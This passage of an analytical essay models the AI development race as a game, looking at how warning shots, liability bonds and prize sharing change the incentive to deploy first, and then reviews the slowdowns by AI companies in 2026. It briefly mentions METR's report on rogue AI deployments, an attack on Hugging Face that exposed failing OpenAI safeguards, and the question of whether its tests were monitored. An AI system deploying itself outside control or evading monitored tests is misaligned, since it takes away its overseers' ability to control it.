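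Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Tan's comparison does not include the last column of this table.

| Cost of disaster to each player | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +30 | −40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |

In both rows, a player's payoff is 70 higher if it deploys first than if it follows. A *warning shot* that convinces both players that the harm from a disaster, D, is 1,000 rather than 200 therefore gives neither a reason to let the other go first. It can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's is 70%, deploying first also reduces the harm it expects by a tenth of D, which is 20 when D is 200 and 100 when D is 1,000.

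Liability works differently, because only the leader pays it. If the leader also had to pay P when its system proved unsafe, its payoff would be:

Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)(D + P) − I

P does not cancel, and it raises the value at which leading beats following to [I + (1 − π)P]/[(1 − 2S)π]. In the example, a liability of 350 is enough to remove the advantage of going first. P would have to be 2D, or 2,000 in the second row, to make the leader take full account of the harm to both players. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe but argues that smaller sums would still help.

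The leader would have to deposit the money before deployment and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. This would help enforce a trigger. Le Menestrel and Rode suggest a similar bond for companies with hazardous products. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, but in the second row the follower would need to get about 49% of it for the leader to wait as long as is best for both.

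The result depends on strong assumptions. The players care only about average outcomes and would suffer equally from a disaster. In the basic version, they are also equally likely to build a safe system. Second place is worth little or nothing. Most importantly, each player assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy.

The last column of the example shows why that assumption matters. When a disaster costs 200, a player gains by deploying even if its rival has promised to wait. When it costs 1,000, a player does worse by deploying than if both wait, so neither would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly concluded in a 2025 RAND study that restraint can be stable if the cost of disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the AGI race is already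 under way. The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals already racing could come to trust each other.

A warning shot may also change π, the chance that the system is safe, and π does not cancel. If an accident lowers both players' estimates of π from 80% to 40%, the advantage of going first falls from 70 to 30. OpenAI learned more from the Hugging Face attack about how badly its safeguards worked than about how much harm a catastrophe would do. So even in Tan's model, such an attack should weaken the incentive to race, though in this example it would not remove it.

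### The slowdowns of 2026

Tan published the argument in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026, so it was a real forecast of what would happen after a warning shot. In July OpenAI paused some of its training and postponed a large run, though no rival had agreed to do the same. The pause counts against a simple reading of the forecast. But the attack had also exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and public criticism that its rivals did not face, and in Tan's model, harm that falls on one developer alone can slow a race.

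Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The statements followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of a threat to humanity, according to Huamani and Chan (2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The companies' proposals depended on cooperation between them and, to some extent, on government regulation. This looks more like the RAND version of the game, in which each player would wait if it could rely on the others to wait. Huamani and Chan list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

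Two companies acted without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic began to adopt outside evaluators embedded in the company, according to Mills (2026), in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*, and OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work. Neither step required a company to let a rival overtake it, and OpenAI's known delays to its models lasted only weeks. Second place was also still valuable, since several developers sell competing models at the same time. The events of 2026 show that developers will accept short delays after a warning shot, but Tan's prediction about a race for a decisive lead remains untested.

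### Where AI differs from the older cases

Warnings about AI can come true quickly. The attack on Hugging Face began 53 days after METR's report on rogue deployments, whereas even the unusually quick American ban on CFC spray cans took four years. A legislature that first heard of the danger from METR could hardly have passed a law in time, so prevention depended on OpenAI or on rules already in force. One advantage of a short wait is that the executives who dismissed a warning are usually still in charge when it comes true.

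Many of the people best placed to warn work for the companies they would be warning about. Exxon had scientists in that position, but university researchers could measure carbon dioxide themselves. Only OpenAI's staff and the outsiders it admitted could find out whether its tests were monitored. Employees can therefore give much more specific warnings than outsiders, but their employer can fire them, and investigators such as METR can lose their access.

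Meyer's advice to take professional risks is harder to follow when the risk is losing access to the evidence. The European Environment Agency reports that many scientists were harassed after giving early warnings, and cites some evidence that younger scientists avoid controversial subjects as a result. Among other measures, it suggests extending whistleblower laws to protect them. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, said at the event MIT News covered that many warners "have a special talent for burning bridges". Legal protection might keep such people employed, but it can't make their colleagues listen to them.

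AI developers also issue some of the most serious warnings themselves. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The makers of leaded petrol never said anything similar about their product. Disbelief therefore explains inaction on AI less well than it explained inaction on lead.

Yet an executive who believes the danger is real may conclude that it would be safer if their company developed the technology first, which is the extra incentive in Tan's model. Developers also give up very little by issuing a public warning. A warning is better evidence of concern when the company gives something up because of it, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

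### What twelve chosen cases cannot prove

The result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. If Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra replaced Grok and the unmonitored tests, the comparison would show AI developers acting in time on all four warnings instead of two. The cases are also not independent, since two concern CFCs and two concern OpenAI within the same year. Anyone who codes the cases already knows how they ended, which makes it easy to judge that a remedy was cheap or the evidence clear.

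The clearest pattern in the table is that decision-makers acted in time on all three warnings they gave themselves, but on only two of the other nine. If the five successes were spread at random among the twelve cases, they would include all three of those warnings about once in 22 tries. But the table has six columns in which to look for a pattern, and if they were independent, at least one would show a pattern this strong by luck about a quarter of the time. The pattern is also nearly circular, because a central banker who worries privately and does nothing may leave no warning for anyone to count.

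The table also contains no known false alarms, so it can't show whether the features that get a warning acted on are related to whether it is right. The American swine flu programme of 1976 had most of those features. The government's own advisers gave the warning, one government could act on it, companies knew how to make a vaccine, and the cost was small compared with that of a pandemic. The government acted in time, but no pandemic occurred.
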